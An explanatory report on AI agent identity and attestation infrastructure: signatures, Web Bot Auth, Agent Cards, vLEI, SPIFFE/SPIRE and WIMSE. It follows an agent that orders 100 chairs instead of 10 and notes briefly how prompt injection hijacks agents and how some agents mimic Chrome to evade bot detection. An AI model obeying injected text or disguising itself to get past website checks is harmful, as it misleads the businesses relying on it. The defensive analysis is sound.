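# What agent identity and attestation infrastructure can and cannot guarantee

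## What do agent identity and attestation mean?

Agent identity and attestation infrastructure consists of the credentials, signed records and hardware checks that organisations use to tell AI agents apart, limit what they may do and keep evidence of what they did. An agent is an AI model combined with instructions, tools and credentials that let it take actions as well as produce text. Companies now let agents buy goods, call other companies' services and change data, and whoever receives an agent's request wants to know who sent the agent and whether to do what it asks. No single tool is enough to determine this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current best practice on agent IDs (identifiers that outside parties can check) as a combination of delegated authority, cryptographic authentication and infrastructure-level attribution.

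Websites, banks and software publishers have used most of the underlying techniques for decades. The newer part is giving the cryptographic key to an AI agent, a program whose next action depends on the text it has just read.

### The agent and the parties around it

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that can decide and act on their own "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". In the usual design it describes, an agent takes in instructions, fetches any further material they call for, passes it to a reasoning model, and then may take an action and return a response. The agent can repeat this loop many times in one task, so its actions may depend on material that nobody had seen when the issuer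 gave it a credential.

Suppose a firm tells its agent to buy 10 office chairs for at most €2,000. The firm is the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent or puts it to use, which could be the firm itself or a software company that sells purchasing agents as a service. The developer trained the model inside the agent. The chair supplier is the relying party, which makes a decision (here, whether to ship) based on a credential, an attestation or a log.

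One company can fill several of these roles. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that many developers also deploy, and that deployers can form chains. For example, one company may run a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a third. Published vocabularies often blur the roles. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, defines an "agent provider" as the organisation responsible for creating, training, deploying "and/or" hosting the agent. That field might name any of four companies, so it is little help to a supplier with a complaint. The same problem exists outside AI, and NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity warns that many of its terms "lack a single, consistent definition".

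### The order for 100 chairs

The firm's agent holds a credential, which is signed data that a program or person presents to show who it is or what it may do. This credential allows the agent to spend up to €20,000. The supplier receives a correctly signed order for 100 chairs at €18,000.

Nothing looks odd to the supplier. The price works out at €180 a chair, below the €200 the firm had in mind, and the total is within the credential's limit. The €2,000 figure appears only in the firm's instruction, which the supplier never saw.

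This order could have come about in several ways. The model may have misread the quantity or ordered extra to get a volume discount. The agent may have read a web page containing text that made it follow instructions from someone other than its principal, an attack known as prompt injection. A thief may have copied the signing key. A manager may have changed the instruction. Or the firm may have wanted 100 chairs, then run short of cash and decided to blame the software.

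*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) raises the same problem using the example of an agent that books a trip over its user's budget. It suggests that working out who should bear the cost would require knowing which parties were involved, what authority they had and what they did. Each mechanism described below supplies evidence about some of these separate facts, and the test for each is what it shows about the 100 chairs.

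### Digests, signatures and certificates

To sign the order, the agent's software first computes a digest, also called a hash: a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if the file changes. An order for 10 chairs and an order for 100 have different digests. The software then combines the digest with a private key, which is a secret number, to produce a digital signature. The supplier's software computes the digest of the order that arrived and checks it against the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may know. In symbols, with *m* for the message and *H* for the function that computes digests:

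*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*) = valid or invalid

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) says digital signatures are mainly used to detect unauthorised changes to data and to authenticate the signatory. In a dispute, the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence that the claimed signatory produced it, which the standard calls non-repudiation.

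That term overstates what the mathematics guarantees. The mathematics links a signature to a key, but the signature can be linked to a signatory only if the key has been kept secret. The standard tells signatories to guard their private keys, and it warns that conformance does not make a particular implementation secure, let alone the system around it. In the chair case, a valid signature is good evidence that the supplier did not invent the order or add a zero to it afterwards. But it gives no evidence of whether a manager changed the instruction or an attacker hijacked the agent, because the same software uses the same key in both cases.

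A public key is only a number, so the supplier also needs a reason to connect it with the firm. A certificate provides one. It is a statement, signed by an issuer the supplier already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given name for a given period. Another certificate may cover the issuer's own key, and the chain ends at one of a small set of keys that the supplier's software accepts without further proof. Issuers vary widely in how much they check before signing. An ordinary website certificate is evidence that the server belongs to the domain in the address bar, but not that the company behind the domain pays its bills or keeps its agents under control.

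All of this assumes that nobody can compute a signature without the private key, an assumption that may not hold indefinitely. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and did not name the affected methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the US National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software, though the agency does not describe them as broken in its guidance. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that should also withstand quantum computers, and urges organisations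 to move to them faster. Matishak and Martin also note that a US executive order sets a 2031 deadline for digital signatures on high-value systems. A signed order from 2026 produced in a lawsuit in 2036 may therefore be weaker evidence than it was when it arrived, unless someone kept independent proof of when it was made.

### Authentication, authorisation and attestation

Authentication means checking who or what is making a request, and authorisation means deciding what that requester may do. Flanagan observes that knowing which software is making a request is little reason to grant it, and that a service can verify that an agent is authorised to act without learning who authorised it. Similarly, a cinema ticket admits whoever holds it.

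Both checks succeed on the chair order. The supplier authenticates the firm's agent, and €18,000 is within the €20,000 that the credential allows. The gap between €20,000 and €2,000 opened when the firm delegated, that is, passed part of its authority to the agent. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. Such a gap is easy to leave because a firm that does not know what it will need next month tends to set a round, generous limit.

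Attestation is a signed statement about the properties of something, such as a machine, a program or a model file. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* defines it broadly, as a cryptographic proof about where an agent came from, whether anyone has tampered with it, how it operates or whether it follows particular policies. These properties need different kinds of evidence. In remote attestation, a processor measures which software a machine has loaded and signs the result. The processor has no comparable way to measure whether an agent follows a policy on careful purchasing. Someone has to judge that, and the signature shows only who signed the judgement.

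### Four things that people call an agent's identity

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four kinds of identity and argues that confusing them leads to tools that do not fit the problem. The table follows this division and adds the chair order.

| Identity of | Typical evidence | How long it lasts | In the chair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model file | A digest of the file; published documentation | Until retraining | The model that the developer trained |
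| The configured agent (prompt, tools, memory) | A digest of the prompt; a description that the deployer publishes | A session or a task | The purchasing agent, told to buy 10 chairs |
| The running process | A short-lived certificate or token | Often minutes | The program that sent the order |
| The delegated authority | A signed token that leads back to the principal | As long as the grant | Permission to spend €20,000 |

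A digest identifies a model file exactly, but many customers may run the same file, and under this scheme their agents all share one model identity however differently they behave. Otsuka and colleagues locate most of the weaknesses in the configured agent, because an attacker can alter a prompt, steal a credential or abuse a tool without touching the model. Credentials for running processes are technically the most mature, but they authenticate "the container and not the content". Delegated authority differs from the others, as they concede, because a model, an agent or a process can each carry it.

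Even when all four are correct, the supplier can still get an order for 100 chairs. An agent that the firm configured, running the developer's genuine model on the right server with a real grant of €20,000, can place that order.

Designers also disagree about which identity a credential should express. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for login systems, outlines three patterns. An organisation can treat the agent as another service and add the model's name, provider and version to the service's token. It can derive the agent's identity from a user's session, which keeps the agent distinct from the user but tied to the user's authority. Or it can give every running instance a globally unique identifier. Chan and colleagues define an instance as roughly one chat session with one user, and they count a regenerated response as a new instance.

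### How agents differ from people

A passport works because its holder has only one body, which changes slowly and can be compared with the photograph. An agent has no equivalent. Anyone who holds the model file, the configuration and the key can copy all three and run a hundred instances that present the same credential. The deployer can rewrite the prompt between two orders, and the process may start, place an order and stop within seconds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procurement agent whose workload identity (a credential that a running program receives after the infrastructure has checked its properties) is valid for minutes. An agent also has no legal standing, so a claim for the €18,000 has to be made against a person or a company.

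Practice lags behind these designs. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. If five agents share one key, a record of the key's use cannot show which agent used it.

Designs also differ on which changes an agent's identity should survive. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) objects to tying an agent permanently to a network address, a device or a model instance, because its identity would then depend on temporary conditions. A durable identifier avoids this, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent itself is unchanged. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for long-lived agents, can record that events before and after a move to a new runtime belong to the same actor, but it leaves open whether the memory, model, policy or behaviour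 is still the same. Otsuka and colleagues describe the opposite approach, which puts a digest of the model's parameters into the identity document, so that any modification of the model, even a routine update, invalidates the identity. If "the firm's purchasing agent" has paid a supplier promptly for two years, the supplier has learnt something about the firm, but whether it has learnt anything about the current agent depends on what the firm has changed.

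Sources differ on how new these problems are. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles. Flanagan, reporting on a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, found much of the discussion familiar, with old problems occurring at greater speed and scale. Flanagan seems to be right about copying and short lifetimes, because ordinary cloud software is also copied and short-lived. Otsuka and colleagues have a stronger case on behaviour. They stress that the same model can respond differently to the same input, but randomness is probably the smaller part of the problem. Even without randomness, an agent could order 100 chairs because of a sentence on a web page, while its credentials stayed valid.

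### How to state a guarantee

Chan and colleagues list four conditions that are necessary, but not sufficient, for a party to trust an ID it receives. The ID must be the one its author created, the claimed author must be the actual author, the ID must belong to the instance in question, and the party must trust the author. Encrypted connections, signatures and methods that bind an ID to an agent's output can support the first three. The fourth is a judgement about a person or organisation, which cryptography does not supply.

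A label such as "verified agent" leaves out all of these conditions. A relying party can use a guarantee once it knows five things: what the mechanism proves, about what, at what time, checked by whom, and on which assumptions. For the signature on the chair order, these are as follows.

| Part | The signature on the order |
|---|---|
| What is proved | Something with access to the private key signed this exact text |
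| About what | The order for 100 chairs at €18,000, and the key; nothing about the firm's instruction |
| At what time | At some moment before the supplier's check; a date in the text is only what the signer put there |
| Checked by whom | The supplier's software, when the order arrived |
| On which assumptions | Only the firm's agent could use the key; the issuer connected the key with the right firm; the algorithm is still sound |

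The entry for time is easy to neglect. If the supplier checks the order at nine in the morning and loads the lorry at five, it relies on a credential that the firm may have cancelled at noon.

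## Can a website or company tell whose agent it is dealing with?

If a deployer chooses to sign its agent's requests, a website can check that today's request comes from the same source as last week's. Identifying the company behind that source takes a further check. The schemes below differ mainly in who carries out and pays for that check, and in how hard it is for a dishonest deployer to start again under a new name.

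### An ID for each conversation

Chan and colleagues proposed that deployers give an ID to every instance of an AI system, which in most cases means every chat session. The ID holds a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance, and a set of attributes. An attribute is any information that could help someone decide how to deal with the instance, and the ID can contain it or link to it. They suggest that deployers start with these attributes: a system card (a document describing the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

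Deployers would issue the IDs, since they can usually see when a new instance starts. They would need rules for unclear cases, such as when a user reopens a saved chat. Chan and colleagues would keep the old ID in that case, because the earlier conversation still affects how the instance behaves. Users could get around this rule fairly easily, for example by pasting an old conversation into a new chat.

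The proposal includes three hypothetical cases. In the first, a shopping agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent can move on to the next forum, where it has a different key. If the agent shows every forum the same ID, the deployer receives several complaints about one instance and can shut it down. In the second, a person wants to know that nobody has hijacked an agent before sending it sensitive information. An auditor searches the agent's history for prompt injections and adds a certification to its ID, but has to see the whole history to do this. In the third, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several deployers to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that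 the police could probably trace these calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save them time.

Services could also use IDs to penalise repeat offenders. Chan and colleagues do not develop this use in detail, but they suggest that services could use IDs to track and discourage abuse, and that people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. This seems the weakest use for an instance-level ID, because anyone can get a new instance by opening a new chat. A penalty would therefore have to fall on the user or the deployer, but Chan and colleagues think an ID should perhaps identify the user only where the stakes are high.

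If the order for 100 chairs had arrived with such an ID, the supplier could have looked up the system's incidents and might have found earlier cases of over-ordering. The ID would probably be more useful afterwards, because the supplier could give it to the deployer, whose records may show the session in which the firm asked for 10 chairs.

All of this depends on the deployer keeping good records and updating the attributes. A link to an outdated document still passes every cryptographic check, and Chan and colleagues treat accuracy as separate from verifiability. They note that as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

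### How Web Bot Auth works

Some companies already use a simpler scheme called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, describes the scheme. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

Websites currently recognise bots mostly by their user-agent string and IP address. The user-agent string is a label that a program sends to identify itself, and any other program can copy it. The IP address is the network address that a request comes from. On a rented cloud machine, this address belongs to the cloud company and may carry a reputation from an earlier customer. A deployer could instead agree a secret password with every website, but that is impractical beyond a few partners. Web Bot Auth replaces these methods with a signature, in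 four steps.

1. **Key directory.** The deployer creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed path on its own website. It serves the file over an encrypted connection, so anyone who fetches it can check which host it came from.
2. **Signed request.** The agent's software adds three headers to each request. They carry the signature, a list of what the signature covers (along with its creation time, its expiry time and a digest of the key), and the address of the directory. The signature must cover the directory's address and at least the host that the request is for.
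3. **Lookup.** The receiving website reads the directory's address, fetches the file and picks the key that matches the digest. It normally keeps a copy, so later requests need no new fetch.
4. **Check.** The website verifies the signature and the times. Meunier and Major advise websites to keep three outcomes apart: verified, invalid, and unverified, which covers cases such as a directory that is temporarily offline.

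The website gets a web address and a key published there. It can log, limit or block that address as it now does with IP addresses, without any earlier contact with the deployer. Because the address is the identifier, the deployer can change its keys without losing its history.

A website that looks up keys carelessly can still credit a request to the wrong company. Suppose it stores all the keys it has fetched together and searches them without checking which directory each came from. An attacker signs a request with its own key, which the website already has, but gives the address of a reputable company's directory. The website finds the key and credits the request to the company. The company cannot notice or stop this, because nobody fetches its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up the address and the key together.

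### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the message. They say it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The chair supplier would want to know all three.

It is harder than it looks to tell who operates an agent, because the signer is often a platform. *The age of agents* (Lee, 2025), an announcement from Cloudflare, introduced a category of "signed agents" that end users direct while the platform signs the requests. Cloudflare's own remote browser belongs in this category and does not qualify for the company's older category of verified bots. A scanning tool that runs on the same browser does qualify as a verified bot, because one known owner directs everything the tool sends and it has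 its own signature. If the chair-buying firm's agent works through a rented browser, the supplier may learn only which browser company the order came through, and that company has many other customers.

A second problem is that a signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. A signature that covers only the host is valid for any page on that host, and for any content, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The deployer can have the agent sign the path as well. To protect the body of the request, which normally contains the quantity in an online order, the agent also has to add a digest of the body and sign that, but the draft does not require this.

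The supplier could therefore receive a validly signed request for 100 chairs from an agent that asked for only 10. Anyone able to read the first request, such as an intruder in a logging system, could copy its headers onto a second one. The signature described earlier prevents this because it covers the text of the order. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and a compulsory digest would make every agent hold a message in memory before sending it. This makes sense for a search crawler, but a supplier taking orders should ask for the digest, and preferably also for a number that the agent may use only once.

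The draft also has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals one, the deployer can delete it from the directory, but each website goes on accepting the key until it refreshes its saved copy of the directory. The sample directory in the draft allows websites to keep a copy for a day, so a supplier that fetched the directory just before the deletion could accept the thief's orders for nearly a day afterward.

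Finally, a deployer can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

### Adding a name or a company

Several other schemes connect an agent to something more informative than a web address.

Agents use the A2A protocol to send one another tasks. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent and how to reach it, and the publisher can sign the card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software company API7, notes that signing is optional and that clients should verify a signature if there is one. According to material from the Agentic AI Foundation, the client's software puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and then checks the signature with a key from a key set. The signature's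 own header gives the address of that key set, so an impostor can write and sign a card, point to its own key set and pass the check. The client is protected only if it limits which signers it accepts to those chosen beforehand, and the API7 guide leaves that choice to whoever runs the client.

Agent Name Service, which is still a set of draft specifications, ties an agent's name to an internet domain. *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, published by the project, uses the example of an agent at payments.example.com. Another agent can check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the other side holds the right key. A registration authority handles registrations and a transparency log records them, which should help a domain's owner spot a registration it did not make. But a domain name identifies a company only to someone who knows which domain that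 company uses. If a supplier does not know whether its customer uses a .com or a .net address, a fraudster can register the other one and pass every check. The project also says that applications "still decide what a peer may do".

KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, relies on credentials from third parties. The identity company Vouched donated the specification to an industry body in March 2026, and Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes its main parts. An agent has a decentralised identifier, which its holder can create without a central registry, and carries verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about it from an issuer. In early demonstrations, merchants could check which agent was buying, for which person and with what permission. The merchant's software can verify who signed each statement,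 but the statements' reliability depends on how carefully the issuer checked them. The guarantees also depend on which of three conformance levels an organisation meets. At the first level it can keep using ordinary login tokens, and support for revoking credentials starts only at the second.

The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, or vLEI, involves by far the most checking. It builds on the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies an organisation. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, puts the number of organisations with a code at more than 3.4 million. Kech heads the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs the system and so has an interest in its spread, but makes a fair point that a hardware key can show that an agent is running on a particular device but not that it represents, for example, a licensed importer in Rotterdam.

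GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out how an approved issuer connects a company with a key. The issuer first establishes the identity of the company's representatives, either from identity documents or through a national scheme such as Singapore's SingPass. It then meets them in a live video session, where the rules forbid video filters and avatars. The issuer sends a message unique to that session, and each representative signs it to prove control of a key. Two of the issuer's staff must approve the credential. If the company has appointed two or more representatives, at least two of them must also sign.

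Even so, the framework warns that a valid credential does not assert that the company is "trustworthy, honest, reputable in its business dealings" or "safe to do business with". The framework does make the company liable if its representatives misuse the credential, but it is less clear whether an AI agent counts as a representative.

The rules so far cover companies and people. To include agents, GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, which an officer such as the chief financial officer would issue to an agent's key. It would list the permitted actions and counterparties, any spending limit and the period of validity. A recipient could then follow the signatures from the agent to the officer to the company. This is a working paper, and GLEIF has not yet defined the credential's format or decided whether an agent may pass its mandate on to another agent.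 The paper also lists as unsolved how to show that the running agent has the configuration the officer approved.

Checking such a chain quickly also means relying on slightly old information. By the working paper's estimate, a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond to verify if the recipient already has copies of the keys and revocation records, and several seconds if it has to fetch them. A payment network handling 28 million purchases a day will want to use the copies, but may then miss that a company cancelled a mandate a few minutes ago. A chair supplier with a few dozen orders a day can wait several seconds to fetch the current records.

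The vLEI would be the most useful scheme for this supplier, although the order for 100 chairs would still pass. It would show which registered company the agent belongs to and, if the mandate credential comes into use, which officer set the €20,000 limit.

### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents, using public information up to 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven agents had published user-agent strings and IP ranges that a website could check. Six agents used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local IP addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

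These numbers are rough because the researchers read documentation and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their makers have written down. Thirteen of the 30 are enterprise platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the business that uses them. The count of signers probably also understates how far signing had spread, because the index lists products and much of the signing happens on the platforms they run on. In August 2025, Lee had already named ChatGPT Agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as Cloudflare's first signed agents, and the last three are not in the index. The figures are also almost a year old and predate the working group's September draft, so the number of signers may well be higher now.

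Some deployers have a reason not to sign, because websites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself. Staufer and colleagues report that the maker of Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant and need not obey the rules that websites set for crawlers. Amazon has threatened to sue Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, does not identify itself. Deployers that sign may be worse off than those that don't unless websites offer signed agents benefits such as faster access or fewer challenges.

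### Cheap new identities

A voluntary ID therefore mostly identifies deployers willing to be found. Website operators worry more about those that aren't, but recognising the willing ones is still useful because it leaves less traffic to be suspicious of.

Blocking works as a punishment only if a new identity is expensive. Suppose that abusing an identity once is worth *g* to a deployer, and that replacing the identity costs *c*, including the value of any good reputation lost with it. The threat of a block deters the deployer only if

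*c* > *g*

A fraudster who buys €18,000 of chairs on credit and disappears can register another domain for perhaps €10. The cost of a new identity varies a good deal between schemes.

| Scheme | Who checks before the identity exists | What a blocked deployer needs to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | The deployer itself | A new chat |
| Web Bot Auth | Nobody | A new web address |
| Signed Agent Card | Nobody, unless clients accept only signers they know | A new key and a new card |
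| Agent Name Service | A registration authority, which ties the name to a domain | A new domain |
| KYA-OS | Whoever issues the credentials | A new identifier, and an issuer willing to vouch for it |
| vLEI | An approved issuer, in a live session | Another company with an identifier, and people to represent it |

Meunier and Major rule out one trick, in which an agent adds meaningless text after a question mark in its address to look like a new party each time. But a new subdomain still counts as a new identifier. A website can respond by judging whole domains, so that a fresh start costs as much as a new domain. Even the vLEI is not an absolute barrier, since in many countries a determined fraudster can set up a company, but each attempt takes longer and leaves more evidence.

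A blocked user can also get around the block with someone else's help. Chan and colleagues point out that a person with a good ID can buy something and hand it on, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager.

A website that refused all unsigned traffic to an ordinary shop page would turn away nearly every human customer, because browsers do not sign their requests. Meunier and Major insist that a website can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, including whether it is a machine. A website could refuse only unsigned bots, but it would then have to recognise bots by other means, and the agents that imitate Chrome are the hardest to recognise.

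The rule is more practical on a channel meant only for machines, such as an interface where companies' purchasing software places orders. If the chair supplier accepted only signed orders there, it could count orders by sender, limit each sender's rate and notice when a familiar sender behaved unusually. But dishonest senders could sign too, so the supplier would still have to decide which signers to accept. A list of blocked signers fails because a blocked sender can easily create a new identity. A list of approved signers works better against strangers, but whoever decides who gets on a widely used list has a good deal of power over the market.

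Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments. Services could ask for IDs where agents move large sums or contact people, and could rate-limit agents without IDs rather than block them. They also worry about people who run agents on their own machines and have no deployer to issue an ID. For them, they suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates. Free, automatic IDs would be fair to hobbyists, but someone the supplier had just blocked could get one just as easily.

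The supplier's other option is to accept new identities but trust them less, for instance by asking for payment in advance on the first few orders. This mostly burdens honest newcomers. The firm that ordered the chairs would not be affected. It has a known name and a two-year record of paying promptly, so the supplier would probably ship its 100 chairs on credit without further checks.

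## What does workload identity prove about a running agent?

Knowing which firm placed the order for 100 chairs doesn't show which of the firm's programs sent it. Workload identity addresses this by having the infrastructure check properties of each running program before issuing it a short-lived credential. The technique is mature and protects well against stolen passwords. But it covers less of an AI agent than of ordinary software, because the prompt, the memory and often the model are outside the program that the infrastructure checks.

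### Long-lived keys and the Drift theft

The older method is the API key, a static credential. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) notes that state-backed attackers look for these keys because they give lasting and often broad access. A copy of a key works as well as the original. People tend to put off replacing a key because doing so can break every program that uses it.

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call static API keys "an antipattern" for agents. Engineers at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta wrote the draft, and an Internet Engineering Task Force working group had adopted it by September. Many organisations still run agents on shared keys. Otsuka and colleagues put the share at 45.6%, but that figure is second-hand and only a rough guide.

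*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) gives a plausible reason why agents share credentials. Customers of an agent platform may create a new agent for each chat channel or code repository, but the person creating the agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use. As a result, all the customer's agents end up sharing one credential. Carleton works at Anthropic, though this is a personal draft.

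A theft in August 2025 shows the danger of long-lived credentials. Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies used on their websites, held tokens that let it read its customers' data on other companies' services, mainly Salesforce, which stores sales records. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an attacker got into the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June. From 8 August to at least 18 August, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. *Salesloft hacked via GitHub and AWS in March, Mandiant finds* (iTnews) lists companies with considerable security expertise among those affected, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, CyberArk and Google.

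Salesforce received valid tokens and released the data, so the attackers did not need a flaw in its platform (Krebs on Security, 2025). The damage spread beyond Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the chatbot as potentially compromised. Salesforce later restored its connection to Salesloft's other products but kept Drift disabled.

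### How SPIRE issues a credential

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of standards for naming programs and letting them prove their names to one another. SPIRE, the project's own implementation of those standards, consists of a central server and a small program on every machine. The documentation calls this program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, so this section calls it a helper.

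An administrator starts by registering each program, which means writing down a name and the conditions for receiving it. In an example from Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, a program gets the name "billing/payments" only if it meets four conditions. It must run on an Amazon machine in a certain security group, in the payments section of the company's cluster, under a certain service account (a login for programs), and in a container started from one particular image. The image is the package of code and files that the container starts from. The chair-buying firm could register its purchasing agent in the same way. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next:

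1. The helper proves which machine it is on. On a rented Amazon machine, it obtains an identity document from Amazon and passes it to the server, which checks it with Amazon. On the firm's own hardware, the proof might be a key in a security chip or a code that works once.
2. The server sends the helper the registration entries for programs that may run on that machine.
3. The purchasing agent starts up and requests a credential from the helper, without giving a password. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system, looks up properties such as its user account and service account, and compares them with the entries.
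4. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate with its registered name. The helper generates the key on the machine, so the key never crosses the network, and the server signs the certificate.
5. The helper supplies a new key and certificate before the old ones expire. The default lifetime is one hour.

A program that keeps its secrets in a password vault still needs a password to open the vault. SPIRE removes the need for that password, so a developer can't paste it into the code, where an intruder could find it.

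SPIRE only handles authentication. Vega lists access rights among the things the project does not manage, so a separate system has to decide whether "purchasing" may spend €20,000.

### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The Drift tokens were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A SPIFFE certificate, by contrast, works only for a program that can prove it has the matching private key. When two programs open an encrypted connection, each presents its certificate and uses its private key to provide this proof, without sending the key. SPIFFE also offers a bearer token for cases where certificates are impractical, so a company that uses SPIFFE may still rely on bearer tokens. Vega recommends certificates whenever possible.

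Certificates identify only the two ends of one connection. Requests inside a company often pass through a gateway that ends the first connection and opens another. If the purchasing agent reaches the payment service through a gateway, the payment service receives the gateway's certificate, not the agent's. Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026), in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, say the receiving program must not treat the two identities as the same unless a protocol or policy establishes the link.

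WIMSE, the working group behind that document, therefore adds a credential that travels with the request. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, describe how the agent sends two items. The first is an identity token *T* from the issuer. The second is a proof that the agent makes for the request:

*T* = Sign(issuer's key; agent's name, agent's public key, expiry)

*P* = Sign(agent's private key; recipient, expiry, one-time number, *H*(*T*))

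The recipient checks the issuer's signature on *T*, takes the agent's public key from it, and uses that key to check *P*. Someone who finds *T* in a log cannot make a new proof, but someone who captures both *T* and *P* can replay them, though only to the same recipient and only until the proof expires, usually within minutes. The recipient should also store the one-time numbers it has seen, though Campbell and Schwenkschuster concede that sharing this record may be hard for a service spread over many servers.

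The proof does not cover most of the request. A compromised gateway could change 10 chairs to 100 in the body of the order, and both signatures would still be valid. WIMSE has another method that closes this gap by having the agent sign the request itself. Kasselman and colleagues report that this method requires a digest of the content, which Web Bot Auth leaves optional. A firm that sends purchase orders through gateways should probably use this WIMSE method.

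### How much a short lifetime helps

Expiry limits what a thief can do with a copied key, and it also serves as a slow form of revocation. Carleton proposes that a platform should retire an agent simply by no longer signing statements for it. The agent may still hold a signed statement, which it can exchange for an access token, and it can use that token until it expires. In the worst case, then, access ends after

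*t* = lifetime of the statement + lifetime of the access token

The statement in Carleton's example lasts five minutes. If access tokens last an hour, a retired agent could keep working for 65 minutes, and an agent that places an order every ten seconds could place 390 orders in that time. This is much shorter than the ten days or more of the Drift theft, but a firm that wants to stop an agent immediately also needs a separate way to do so.

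Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough to protect Drift's customers. The Hacker News reported that the attackers also took refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new access tokens. Carleton's draft forbids services from issuing refresh tokens to agents because access tokens are short-lived and restricted to a particular recipient. Carleton also observes that nobody has yet applied workload identity to connections between agent platforms and outside services, the kind of connection the Drift attackers exploited.

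Expiry also doesn't help much against an intruder who stays on the machine. If the intruder controls the purchasing agent's process, the helper will give that process a fresh key every hour. The SPIRE server is an even better target, because anyone who can alter its database can register programs of their own. A company is usually better off replacing many scattered secrets with SPIRE, but it has to guard that one system very carefully.

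Kasselman and colleagues add an AI-specific rule that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials. Instead, the surrounding program holds the key and signs the requests. A malicious web page then cannot trick the model into revealing the key, but it may still trick the model into requesting 100 chairs, and the program will sign that request.

### What the check misses

When the firm registers a container image, the check covers the agent's own code, such as the loop that calls the model and the connections to its tools. The prompt often comes from a database, and the model may run on the developer's servers, so the check can miss changes to either. If someone changed "10 chairs" to "100 chairs" in the database at noon, or the developer had replaced the model overnight, SPIRE would still renew the credential at one o'clock.

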